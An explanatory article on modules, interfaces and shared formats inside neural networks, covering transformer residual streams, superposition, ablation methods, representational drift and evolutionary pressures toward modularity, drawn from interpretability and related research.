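# Modules and internal interfaces in neural networks

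## Modules, interfaces and how a transformer passes information

A neural network is a program that computes its output from a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the network does well on its examples. Anyone with access to the trained network can inspect every weight and record the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input. But these numbers are not already divided into parts with understandable jobs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such a division. Some of them study whether trained networks form parts without being designed to, and how those parts pass information to each other. Their vocabulary comes from software engineering, the study of complex systems and psychology.

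### Modules, interfaces and formats

A small program from David Parnas's (1972) *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* illustrates the basic terms. The program takes lines of text, produces every version of each line that results from moving words from the front to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. In the design Parnas preferred, one part of the program stores the lines, and no other part accesses its memory directly. A part that needs a character calls a function, CHAR(r, w, c), which returns an integer representing character c of word w in line r.

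The line store is a module because its pieces interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest of the program, and it does an identifiable job. The function calls are its interface, the channel through which one module passes information to another. The format is the fixed rule for encoding that information. Line comes before word, word comes before character, and each integer always stands for the same letter. Someone who intercepted the calls and knew the format could read all the text passing through without knowing how the store works inside. Some researchers hope to do roughly the same with neural networks.

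Parnas's principle of information hiding also shows a limit to what a reader can learn about modules from their interfaces. He wanted programmers to hide each design decision inside one module and to let the interface reveal as little of it as possible. So someone who reads a good interface learns what the modules exchange, but little about how they work or what information they store and never send.

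Herbert Simon, an economist and cognitive scientist, had already described modules more generally in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. In the short run each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way. His example is a building with perfectly insulating outer walls, fairly good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions that split each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after several hours the cubicles within a room are at about the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

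The definition behind the example is a table of numbers r_ij, each giving the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference between them. The rate is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles with no wall in common. If the cubicles are sorted by room, the large rates form square blocks along the diagonal, and every rate outside the blocks is below some small number ε. A smaller ε makes the definition stricter. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building.

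Simon used a parable about two watchmakers to explain why nearly decomposable systems should be common. He also thought that near-decomposability is a large part of why people can understand complex things. But he left open the possibility that the world looks modular partly because people don't notice what isn't modular. Any search for modules in a network could miss non-modular structure in the same way.

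In psychology, Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, used "module" for mental systems, such as those behind perception and language, that work only from their inputs and their own store of information. A standard example, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Fodor listed nine marks of a module, including speed and innateness, but writers on machine learning mostly use a less demanding definition. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, calls a system modular if its subsystems are strongly connected internally and weakly connected to each other. Such modules are typically specialised and largely autonomous.

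A tightly connected cluster of neurons may have no identifiable function, and an identifiable ability such as arithmetic may be spread across the whole network. Neither is a module in the full sense. Researchers look for functions mostly through experiments on behaviour and for tight connections by analysing weights, so they may find different parts with each method.

### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in a learned table to get a vector (a list of numbers) called the token's embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers (OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Each layer computes an update to the vector at each position and adds it to that vector. The vector at each position, as the layers update it, is called the residual stream. After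 the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for each possible next token.

Because layers only ever add to the stream, one can write it out as a sum. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, the stream after layer ℓ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

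Here h₀ is the embedding, Attn_k is what the attention heads of layer k add, and MLP_k is what the neurons in that layer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP) add. The term h′_k is the stream after the heads of layer k have added their output, and it is the input to that layer's neurons. For a model with two layers, the final stream is the embedding plus four updates. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that acts almost like a fixed linear operation for any one input.

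*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. An attention head or neuron reads from the stream by multiplying it by some of its own weights, and writes to the stream by adding a vector to it.

An attention head moves information from one token's stream to another's. To continue "The keys that Anna lost", a model needs the information that "keys" is plural, and a head can copy it from the position of "keys" to the position of "lost", where the model predicts the next word. One set of the head's weights determines which positions it copies from, and a separate set determines what it copies and in what form it writes it. A neuron works within one position. It reduces the stream there to a single number, applies a simple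 nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and adds a fixed output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream.

The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons reading from and writing to it. Elhage and colleagues put its width at hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, there are therefore about 100 neurons per stream dimension in the layers before that point, and the same number in the layers after it. Whatever a component adds to the stream also stays there until a later component subtracts it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this by reading information and writing out its negative.

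Components can avoid interfering with each other by using different subspaces. A subspace is a set of directions within the vector that one can read or remove without affecting the rest, much as one can change an object's height without changing its place on the floor plan. A single head uses a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found layers that write features into small subspaces that later layers read. One of these subspaces, in the early OpenAI model GPT-2, has only three dimensions.

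A transformer's architecture therefore gives it an interface but not a common format. Layer 20 need not write "plural" in the same way as layer 5. Training could in principle produce a separate code for every pair of layers that exchange information, each in its own subspace, and the sum above would still hold. The individual numbers in the stream also have no meaning fixed in advance, because rotating the whole space, and every weight matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A common format, if there is one, must therefore lie in directions that emerged during training, and investigators have to find them for each model.

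### Features and superposition

A feature is a direction in activation space that represents one property or concept. The usual example comes from word embeddings, where subtracting "man" from the vector for "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if one direction represented gender. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect directions. A neuron first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a property in one step if the property lies along a direction, but not if the encoding is more complicated. Later evidence supports a weaker claim than "all features are directions". Barez and colleagues describe linear features as a useful approximation in some settings and list counterexamples.

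A 1,000-dimensional space has at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs to represent far more concepts than that. Superposition means representing more features in a vector than it has dimensions, by using nearly perpendicular directions. Many features can fit this way because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

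*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) shows the catch in two dimensions. It stores three colours as arrows at equal angles in a plane, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). A mixed colour is the sum of its parts. If only green is present, the reading along the red arrow is −1/2 when it should be 0. This error is interference, and a ReLU removes it by setting the negative reading to zero. When red and green are both at full strength, the readings are 1/2 for red, 1/2 for green and −1 for blue, so one can still tell which colours are present. When all three are at full strength, the arrows cancel, and white has the same code as black. The scheme works as long as at most two colours are present at once. In general, superposition works when features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input.

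Small networks learn such arrangements in training. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a toy network to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

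Recovering all the active features from a vector at once is harder than storing them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, reports that a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features to recover every combination of them. Sparse optimisation, a slower method that searches for the shortest list of features that fits the vector, needs a width only about proportional to that number. Knowing each feature's direction is therefore not always enough to recover all the active features.

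It is still unclear how much superposition occurs in large language models, and Barez and colleagues call it a hypothesis. The main evidence for it is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but Shi and colleagues point out that this would also happen if features were perpendicular to each other but not aligned with individual neurons.

### Probes, ablations and double dissociation

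Researchers test whether a network's activations contain information about a property by training a probe, a small model that predicts the property from those activations. A probe might learn to tell from the residual stream at layer 10 whether the input is in French. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Successful probes rank near the bottom of the scale that Shi and colleagues use to grade claims about features.

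Ablation tests whether a network uses a particular part of its activity, by removing or overwriting that part and checking which abilities suffer. For example, an experimenter might set one attention head's output to zero and see whether the model still matches verbs to plural subjects. A single ablation is weak evidence that a part is specialised, however. If it ruins algebra but spares spelling, algebra may be the more fragile ability, which damage anywhere would have hurt first.

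Neurologists faced this problem with patients long before, and they address it with the double dissociation, a pair of injuries in which one harms ability A but not B and the other harms B but not A. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* cites the textbook example from language, in which lesions in Broca's area impair speech production and lesions in Wernicke's area impair speech comprehension. Since each ability survives an injury that damages the other, the difference can't be explained by one simply being more fragile, which suggests that the two depend on partly separate machinery.

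Double dissociations suggest separate modules but do not prove that they exist. *Systemic neuropsychology*, which argues against interpreting brain damage in terms of modules, cites a long literature showing double dissociations in distributed systems, including artificial neural networks, that have no separable parts in any strong sense. Transformers add another difficulty, called the hydra effect. When an experimenter knocks out one component, later ones can partly compensate, so an important component may appear unimportant.

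### Why the visible parts need not be modules

The labelled parts of a transformer, such as neurons, attention heads and layers, may not be its modules. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reviews the reasons for doubt. Single neurons and attention heads respond to several kinds of feature. Whole layers seem too coarse as units, and some representations appear to extend over several layers. Nobody has yet measured whether the labelled parts are modules in Simon's sense, with much weaker interactions between them than within them.

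A circuit is a small set of connected components that produces one behaviour, such as judging which of two numbers is larger. Researchers draw a circuit's boundary around the behaviour they chose to study, and the same head can belong to many circuits. A circuit need not be a module, because a module must interact weakly with everything outside it.

Three questions about trained networks remain. The first is whether they contain modules at all, regardless of how their architecture labels its parts. The second is whether those modules, or the ordinary layers and heads if there are no modules, share a format, so that a given direction means the same thing wherever a component reads it. The third is how much a person who learned the format could read. They might be able to read only the messages that pass on a given input, or the network's whole world-model, the part that represents how things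 outside the network are and how they change.

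## Why cooperating modules would settle on a fixed format

The parts of a transformer share a channel, and training determines how they encode what they send through it. In *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, an essay without experiments, Thane Ruthenis (2022) argues that training should produce a consistent encoding wherever specialised modules have to cooperate.

Ruthenis starts with three sets of unknown programs that someone has to understand from their source code. The first set is in a known language such as Python, so reading is enough. The second set is machine code, changed at random until each program happened to behave like a useful one. Each of these programs has a different structure, so working out one hardly helps with the next. The third set is in a language that nobody knows. Deciphering the language may take as long as deciphering one of the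 random programs, but afterwards the whole set is as readable as Python. Ruthenis thinks different neural networks are like the programs in the second set. But he expects the messages between modules in any one network to be like the third set.

### From two specialists to a format

Ruthenis imagines a Customer who has resources and an Artist who can make any sculpture from a certain set. The Customer must send a message that picks out one sculpture, and the Artist must reply with a message that picks out one package of resources. They need a channel on which every message identifies one action for the receiver. Each side also needs an interpreter, a procedure that turns a message into one of the actions it can take. If there are only a few sculptures, the two can number them and send numbers, but this works only if "1" means the same sculpture each time the Customer places an order.

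Numbering becomes impractical when the set is large. Suppose a sculpture has five attributes, such as the number of figures and their expression, and each attribute has ten possible values. A numbering scheme then needs a table with 10⁵ = 100,000 entries, one for each possible sculpture. If the message lists the attributes one by one, the Artist needs only 5 × 10 = 50 codes. A sixth attribute would increase the table to a million entries but the codes to only 60. With five attributes, messages are five digits long under both schemes, but the Artist has less to store when the attributes are listed. An Artist who knows the 50 codes can also make a sculpture that nobody has ordered before.

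Ruthenis concludes that messages will take on the structure of their subject, and that anyone who knew the rules behind that structure could understand any message. In the example, an eavesdropper needs only ten well-chosen messages to see every code once. He gives two reasons to study a network's interfaces first. Learning one format would make a large part of the network's processing readable, and changing a message should have fewer side effects than changing weights, because the channel exists only to carry messages.

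Whether attributes work better than numbers depends on what customers order. If they only ever want 30 of the 100,000 sculptures, a table of 30 entries is smaller than 50 codes, so a system that minimises storage would use the table. Language is full of new combinations, which favours attributes, but a network could still store some very common combinations whole.

Every trained network also meets the requirement that meanings stay the same, even one as disorderly as a random program. The weights no longer change after training, so each part follows a fixed rule when it encodes content to send to another. Interpretation takes little work only if these rules are also short and many parts of the network share them. The attribute example gives a reason to expect short rules, but not to expect separate pairs of modules to use the same one.

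### One writer and one reader

A small calculation shows how little a single pair of modules constrains its format. Let the content x be two numbers, 3 figures and expression type 5. A writer multiplies x by a matrix W to produce a message, and a reader multiplies the message by a matrix R. If training rewards only correct output, it constrains only the product RW. For any invertible matrix A,

$$(RA^{-1})(AW) = RW$$

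so the pair can switch to a different format without any effect on the output. Suppose W and R are both the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The message is then (3, 5). Now take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The new message is (11, 8), and the new reader recovers 11 − 8 = 3 and −11 + 16 = 5. An eavesdropper who had learned the old format would read the message as an order for 11 figures with expression 8.

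Many training procedures also penalise the sum of the squared weights. This penalty is called weight decay. The sum is 4 for the original W and R and 14 for the new pair, so weight decay rules out this A. It doesn't rule out a quarter turn, which changes the message to (−5, 3) and leaves the sum at 4. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) shows that weight decay limits the free choices in such a network to rotations and reflections, which still leaves infinitely many formats.

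The format can also keep changing after the network has learned its task. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov analysed a two-layer linear network that had learned to reproduce its input and went on training on one random example at a time. Each example shifts the weights slightly. Later training corrects shifts that hurt performance, but nothing corrects a shift that rotates the format and adjusts the reader to match, so these accumulate as a random walk. This is representational drift, a term that neuroscientists use for similar changes in the brain. For random inputs with n independent dimensions, a learning rate η and a weight decay γ, the drift rate of the hidden vector for a given input is

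$$D = \frac{1}{16}\,\frac{\eta^3\gamma^4}{1-\gamma}\,(n-1)(n+2)$$

where D is half the mean squared angle by which the vector turns per training step. With η = 0.005, γ = 0.04 and n = 10, the vector needs roughly 200 billion steps to turn by one radian, or 57 degrees. The rate rises with the cube of the learning rate, so a learning rate ten times higher makes the drift a thousand times faster. Inputs that the network saw often drifted more slowly than rare ones.

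Besides weight decay, inputs that a network has learned to ignore can cause drift. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, found that such inputs caused rotational drift in the format of the relevant inputs in four kinds of small network with different learning rules. The drift was faster when the ignored inputs varied more or had more dimensions. In the simplest network, the drift rate is a sum over the ignored dimensions, so there would be no drift if the network ignored nothing.

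In both studies the task stays the same. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, instead trained networks on one task after another. They trained an image classifier on a sequence of classification tasks and a recurrent network, which processes its input step by step over time, on 18 cognitive tasks. To keep the networks from forgetting earlier tasks, they mixed in stored examples from those tasks. The recurrent network kept an accuracy of at least 95% on almost every old task, but its activations on a fixed set of inputs from the first task changed. After 17 more tasks, their correlation with the original activations was down to 0.59. In the image classifier, the pattern of similarities between inputs was much more stable than the activations themselves. Rotating the activations leaves that pattern unchanged, so this fits the matrix example. Someone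 who had learned the format at one stage of training might therefore be unable to read it at a later stage.

### Many readers

The next step is an inference from this algebra, not a published result, and Ruthenis does not make it. Suppose a second reader, such as a workshop that orders the marble, uses the same message. If the writer switches to the format A and only the first reader adapts, the workshop receives (11, 8) and orders marble for eleven figures. The switch now hurts performance unless the workshop's weights also change. With a hundred readers, the weights of all hundred would have to change together.

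More generally, let S be the matrix that stacks the weights of all the readers that have not adapted. A change of format A is harmless to them only if SA = S. If these readers together use every direction of the message space, the only solution is the identity matrix, so the format cannot change. If they use only the first number, the second can still change. For example, the writer could send (3, 8) instead of (3, 5), replacing the second number with the sum of the two, and a single private reader could recover the 5 by subtraction. This argument therefore predicts stable formats for information that many components read, but makes no such prediction for a private channel between two components.

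Having many readers slows drift but doesn't stop it, because training updates all weights at once, so the writer and its readers can still rotate together. In the two-number example, rotating the format by a small angle θ changes the weights of the writer and each of the K readers by the same amount, for a total squared change of 2(K + 1)θ². If training noise disturbed every weight equally, a format with 99 readers would drift 50 times more slowly than a format with one. This is only a rough guide, because Pashakhanloo found that learning noise produces a different pattern of drift from uniform noise.

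The argument also assumes that the readers use the same message. A writer could instead send each reader a separate copy, in its own subspace and code. Sending two numbers to 99 readers this way would take 198 dimensions instead of two. Elhage and colleagues found that the residual stream is crowded, so private copies of widely used information should take up a lot of its limited space, though superposition reduces the amount. A private code for something that only one attention head needs takes up little space.

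One commenter on Ruthenis's essay suggested that if modules A and B already exchange messages, a new module C could more easily learn their protocol than develop another that B would also have to learn. In a footnote to *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023), Ruthenis expects a system to encode what it learns while running in the same way as what it learned in training, for backwards compatibility, since the same algorithms have to use both.

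Tieleman, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019), in *Shaping representations through communication*, ran an experiment close to the many-readers case. They trained groups of encoders, which compress an image into a vector (its code), and decoders, which reconstruct the image from it. At every training step they paired one encoder with one decoder at random, so each encoder had to produce codes that every decoder could use. Larger groups gave more similar results across training runs. A probe could also read an image's category somewhat better from their codes than from those of encoders that each trained with a single partner.

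But the encoders did not converge completely. Tieleman and colleagues trained a classifier to guess which encoder had produced a given code. With 16 encoders and images of handwritten digits, it was right 9% of the time, close to the 6% expected by chance. With a more varied set of photographs, it was right every time, whatever the size of the group. The decoders had evidently learned to use codes that still differed by encoder. The perfect score doesn't show how much the codes differed, because a classifier can identify an encoder from small differences.

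Studies of neural networks that learn to communicate through messages have also given mixed results. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) reports that larger populations of identical agents did not produce more stable or more compositional codes, meaning codes built from reusable parts like the 50 attribute codes. The paper hypothesizes that size matters only when the agents differ. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a review, describes a later change to the training set-up that did lead larger populations to produce more compositional codes. It also gives the usual explanation for why larger human groups develop more systematic languages: people can't remember a separate variant for every partner. A large network may have room to store many variants, so the number of readers alone may not be enough to force a common format,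 and the pressure should be strongest where capacity is scarce.

Si and Qin's image classifier offers another indirect test. Its early layers drifted more slowly than its later ones, as the many-readers argument predicts, because more of the network depends on the early layers. But Si and Qin attribute the difference to later layers representing more task-specific features, and their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. When they added a penalty that held the old codes in place, the network kept its accuracy on the first task but learned new tasks less well. So a fixed format can have a drawback, at least in a network that is still learning.

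### The modules Ruthenis expects

Ruthenis expects a capable AI system to contain three kinds of module: a world-model, which he describes as a repository of abstractions; a planner, which can search for ways to reach any goal; and a large set of heuristics he calls shards, each triggered by particular situations. Heuristics can favour incompatible actions, so he adds a mechanism that coordinates them. He lists seven interfaces between these parts.

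| Interface | What passes through it | What Ruthenis expects |
|---|---|---|
| World-model to heuristics | The context that triggers each heuristic | A separate interface for each heuristic, with no consistent format |
| Heuristics to coordinator | How strongly each heuristic favours its action | Every heuristic connects to the same mechanism |
| Coordinator to planner | A summary of what the heuristics favour | The planner plugs into a mechanism that already exists |
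| World-model to planner | Knowledge for making plans | The planner's main function |
| Planner to world-model | New abstractions and heuristics | The planner can write to the world-model |
| Planner to its own later planning | Earlier plans and thoughts | Very valuable to read, but perhaps much harder to decode |
| Outside world to the rest of the system | What the system knows about the world | The world-model is itself the interface, so its format is consistent throughout |

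He is most interested in the last interface and the one through which the planner writes to the world-model. He argues that if the world-model has one format throughout, someone who learned that format could read the whole world-model at once. This also requires the network to have a single world-model, which he argues for separately.

His two essays differ on the first row. In the 2022 essay, each heuristic learns its own way of reading the world-model, so there is no common format. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, he argues that the planner and the heuristics must both be able to access any concept, so the concepts must have a consistent format. The matrix example suggests a way to reconcile the two. The world-model can write its messages in one format, while the modules that read them have different weights and use different parts of each message in different ways. For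 example, a heuristic that responds only to the number of figures and another that responds only to their expression can both read (3, 5). Ruthenis expects the insides of the heuristics to be ad hoc, so someone interpreting them would have to work them out one at a time.

The list is a forecast about advanced AI systems, and the interface argument doesn't support it by itself. The argument describes how any modules would communicate if they existed.

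Commenters proposed other divisions. One doubted that the coordinator is a separate module, after paying attention to how he walked. He compared coordination to locks in computing, which stop two programs from using the same resource at once. Each muscle would have a lock, and a second movement that needed the muscle would have to wait. Another commenter suggested thinking of the world-model as long-term memory. Many heuristics might then be programs stored in that memory, which a general mechanism retrieves and runs. If so, the boundary between the world-model and the heuristics is not where Ruthenis puts it.

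### Do the modules need clear boundaries?

Ruthenis's essay begins with the claim that neural networks, like all software, must consist of specialised modules. A commenter who had spent five years reading the source code of InnoDB, MySQL's storage engine, disagreed. He cited row_search_mvcc(), a function that runs in the inner loop of almost every query that retrieves data. It is the product of about 20 years of optimisation, with more than 1,500 lines and references to hundreds of variables, and he saw no clear module boundaries in it. He argued that the easiest way for programmers to add a new behaviour is usually to reuse an existing variable or a combination of two. He suspected that a neural network would likewise connect a neuron to any other neuron that supplied useful information, unless its architecture prevented this.

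A reply defended modularity on three grounds. The function is a small part of the database's code, so the code as a whole is still somewhat modular. Comments divide the function into five phases, which suggests that programmers find it useful to think of it as five parts. Its conditions typically combine four to eight terms, whereas conditions in truly non-modular code would depend on a large share of the hundreds of available variables. According to the reply, nobody yet had a good definition of how to identify such natural divisions in a program.

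The last of these grounds is the strongest because it is a measure of how sparse the interactions are, which is close to Simon's test for near-decomposability. The phase labels are weaker evidence because people wrote them for other people, and a trained network has no such comments. The commenter's example is evidence against the claim that optimised systems always have clean boundaries, but it is weaker evidence against expecting a common format. When code keeps reusing variable 135, many parts of the code come to read it, and each new reader makes the variable's meaning harder to change. A network could therefore have a stable format without modules if many of its ordinary layers and heads read the same information.

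Erik Jenner, who also works on AI safety, argued in the comments that describing a network by its interfaces is a special case of describing a computation at a higher level. This description represents the network as a graph of connected operations, groups the operations into submodules, and ignores how each submodule computes its output, leaving only the messages between submodules. The grouping can be fine or coarse, just as a program has small helper functions inside larger modules. Other kinds of higher-level description might also be useful.

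He developed the idea in *Research agenda: Formalizing abstractions of computations* (2023), which models a computation as a memory state that changes step by step. An abstraction keeps only part of the information in the state. It is consistent if taking a step and then discarding information gives the same result as discarding the information first and then taking a matching step in the simplified version. Suppose a program repeatedly adds 7 to a number. Keeping only the last digit is consistent, because a last digit of 8 always becomes 5, as when 48 becomes 55 or 98 becomes 105. Keeping only the first digit is inconsistent, because a first digit of 4 sometimes stays 4, as when 41 becomes 48, and sometimes becomes 5, as when 48 becomes 55.

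A consistent abstraction isn't always useful, since it could be the full computation itself or keep no information at all. Jenner therefore also wants an abstraction to be as small as possible while still predicting the parts of the output that someone cares about. A description that divides a chess program into a part that proposes moves and a part that evaluates positions could meet these conditions. So could a description that doesn't divide the program into parts, and Jenner hoped to find useful ones of that kind.

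In his comment, Jenner also questioned what makes an interface good. Researchers often look for interfaces that carry little information, because these give a simpler picture of the network. Jenner thought that people would understand the picture only if it described the messages in human concepts, and a narrow channel could carry a code that matches no human concept. He expected the same interfaces to meet both requirements if some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds. Under this hypothesis, different minds studying the same world arrive at the same concepts. He noted that his claim still needed a formal statement.

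## Pressures that make a network divide into modules

Ruthenis describes how modules would communicate but assumes that they form. Researchers have proposed several pressures that could produce them. Many of the experiments come from work on evolution, where networks change by random mutation and selection. Language models instead learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, so a pressure that acts on evolving networks may be absent when language models are trained.

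### Assembly under interruption

In Simon's parable, two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches of 1,000 parts each, and phone calls keep interrupting them. An unfinished assembly falls apart when its maker puts it down. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. For each watch, he makes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies of ten pieces each.

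Suppose each added part carries a 1% chance of interruption. Tempus finishes a watch in about 43 of every million attempts, because 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000043, and an interruption costs him about 100 parts' worth of work. Hora finishes 90% of his assemblies and loses about five parts when the phone rings. Simon multiplied three ratios, for the number of assemblies, the work lost and the chance of success:

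$$\frac{1}{111}\times\frac{100}{5}\times\frac{0.99^{10}}{0.99^{1000}} \approx 4{,}000$$

By this estimate, Tempus takes 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora, but the exact ratio is about half that. If each step has a chance p of interruption, adding n parts in an unbroken run takes ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1)/p steps on average, which gives about 2.3 million steps for Tempus and 111 × 10.6 ≈ 1,170 for Hora. Simon's estimate is too high because it counts only five parts for each of Hora's attempts, although most attempts succeed and take ten.

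The parable explains why stable parts speed up assembly, whatever those parts do, but not why each part should have its own job. Its argument also depends on unfinished work falling apart. A half-trained network doesn't fall apart, because engineers can save its weights and resume training later.

### Goals that change but share sub-goals

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, simulated the evolution of small logic circuits. The circuits had four inputs, X, Y, Z and W, and consisted of NAND gates, which output 0 only if both of their inputs are 1. Each generation, the simulation mutated the wiring and kept the circuits that came closest to a goal. Two of the goals were

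$$G_1 = (X \text{ xor } Y) \text{ and } (Z \text{ xor } W), \qquad G_2 = (X \text{ xor } Y) \text{ or } (Z \text{ xor } W)$$

where "xor" is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. When the goal stayed fixed, the circuits that evolved were tangled, even though the goal itself divides neatly. When the goal kept switching between the two, the circuits developed one module for each xor and a third that combined the results.

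The two goals are "a and b" and "a or b", where a and b are the shared sub-results. The goals disagree whenever exactly one of a and b is true, which happens for 8 of the 16 possible inputs, so each switch requires a large change in behaviour. In a modular circuit, moving two wires can produce that change. Suppose gates P and Q feed a last gate that computes NAND(P, Q). If P and Q both compute NAND(a, b), the output is "a and b". If P instead computes NAND(a, a), which is "not a", and Q computes NAND(b, b), which is "not b", the output is "a or b". A tangled circuit may have no wire that carries a or b alone, and then it lacks this shortcut, which is a disadvantage only if the goal changes.

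Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, measured the advantage of switching between closely related goals, in which an xor sometimes changed to its opposite, "equals". They switched the goal every 20 generations in runs of 100,000 generations. After a few thousand generations, populations often adapted to a switch within a single generation, usually through one or two mutations. Circuits that had evolved under a fixed goal needed about a dozen times as many generations and five times as many mutations to adapt. The circuits from the switching runs also adapted quickly to new goals that combined a function of X and Y with a function of Z and W. They adapted to randomly picked goals as slowly as the fixed-goal circuits, or more slowly. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, reproduced the speed-up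 in a model simple enough to solve with algebra.

Networks can also become modular without switching between goals. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (2013) reports simulations with a modular goal in which mutations that multiplied a connection's strength by a random factor led to modular structure, while mutations that added a random amount did not. Multiplication leaves a connection near zero close to zero, so connections that the goal doesn't need tend to vanish. Gradient descent looks more like the additive rule because it adds a correction to each weight. The resemblance is loose, though, because in a network with several layers the size of the correction also depends on the other weights along the same path.

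### A cost on connections

Long connections in a brain take up space, use energy and delay signals. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested whether pressure to shorten connections could alone produce modules under a goal that never changes. Their networks received an eight-pixel image and had to report whether the left half and the right half both contained a target pattern. In one group, selection favoured only accuracy. In the other, it also favoured a smaller sum of squared connection lengths, but this second criterion counted only 25% of the time.

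Clune and colleagues measured modularity with a score called Q, which compares the number of connections inside clusters with the number expected in a random network. Two equal clusters with no connections between them score 0.5. After 25,000 generations, the median score was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. When they divided each network at its most natural boundary, the left and right inputs fell on opposite sides in 56% of the runs with a connection cost and in none of the runs without one. The cost also raised the median network's accuracy from 98% to 100%.

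To explain this, Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfectly accurate networks throughout the range, including non-modular ones, so selection for accuracy alone did not favour modules. But the perfectly accurate networks with the lowest connection cost were modular. These networks also adapted faster when the task changed from "both sides" to "either side", recovering in a median of 3 generations, against 65 for networks that had evolved without a connection cost.

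In one control experiment, basing the cost on the number of connections worked about as well as basing it on their length, so the effect doesn't depend on geometry. In another, the cost also raised modularity on a task that doesn't divide into parts (reporting whether any four pixels were on), though by less than on the divisible task. A connection cost can therefore produce clusters that match no sub-problem, and these would not be modules in the full sense.

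Weight decay is a much weaker substitute, because it doesn't penalize rotating the format. In the previous section's writer and reader example, each number at first travels along its own connection. Rotating the format by 45 degrees leaves the weight decay penalty unchanged but mixes the two numbers, which raises the count of non-zero weights from 4 to 8 and the sum of absolute weights from 4 to about 5.7. A penalty on the number or absolute size of connections would keep the two paths apart.

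Modules also formed when Jascha Achterberg and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks by gradient descent, giving each unit a position in three-dimensional space and penalizing long connections. Salatiello notes that these networks also resemble the brain in having low average activity and units that respond to mixtures of task variables, and cites evidence that networks with short connections forget less when they learn tasks in sequence.

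### Scarce resources and the shape of the task

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman (2025) tested whether the parts of a network with a modular structure would take on different jobs. They built networks from two densely connected recurrent sub-networks, each with its own input, and varied the number of connections between them. In general, dividing the wiring did not make the sub-networks specialise unless the division was extreme. Specialisation also required separable features in the environment, and it appeared mainly when the network's resources were very limited. It changed while a network processed an input, depending on when information crossed between the sub-networks and how much could cross.

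This weakens any inference from structure to function, so an engineer who finds two weakly connected halves in a trained network can't assume that they do different things. It also suggests that limited capacity matters because a network with spare capacity can process everything in both halves, while a small one doesn't have room to duplicate the work.

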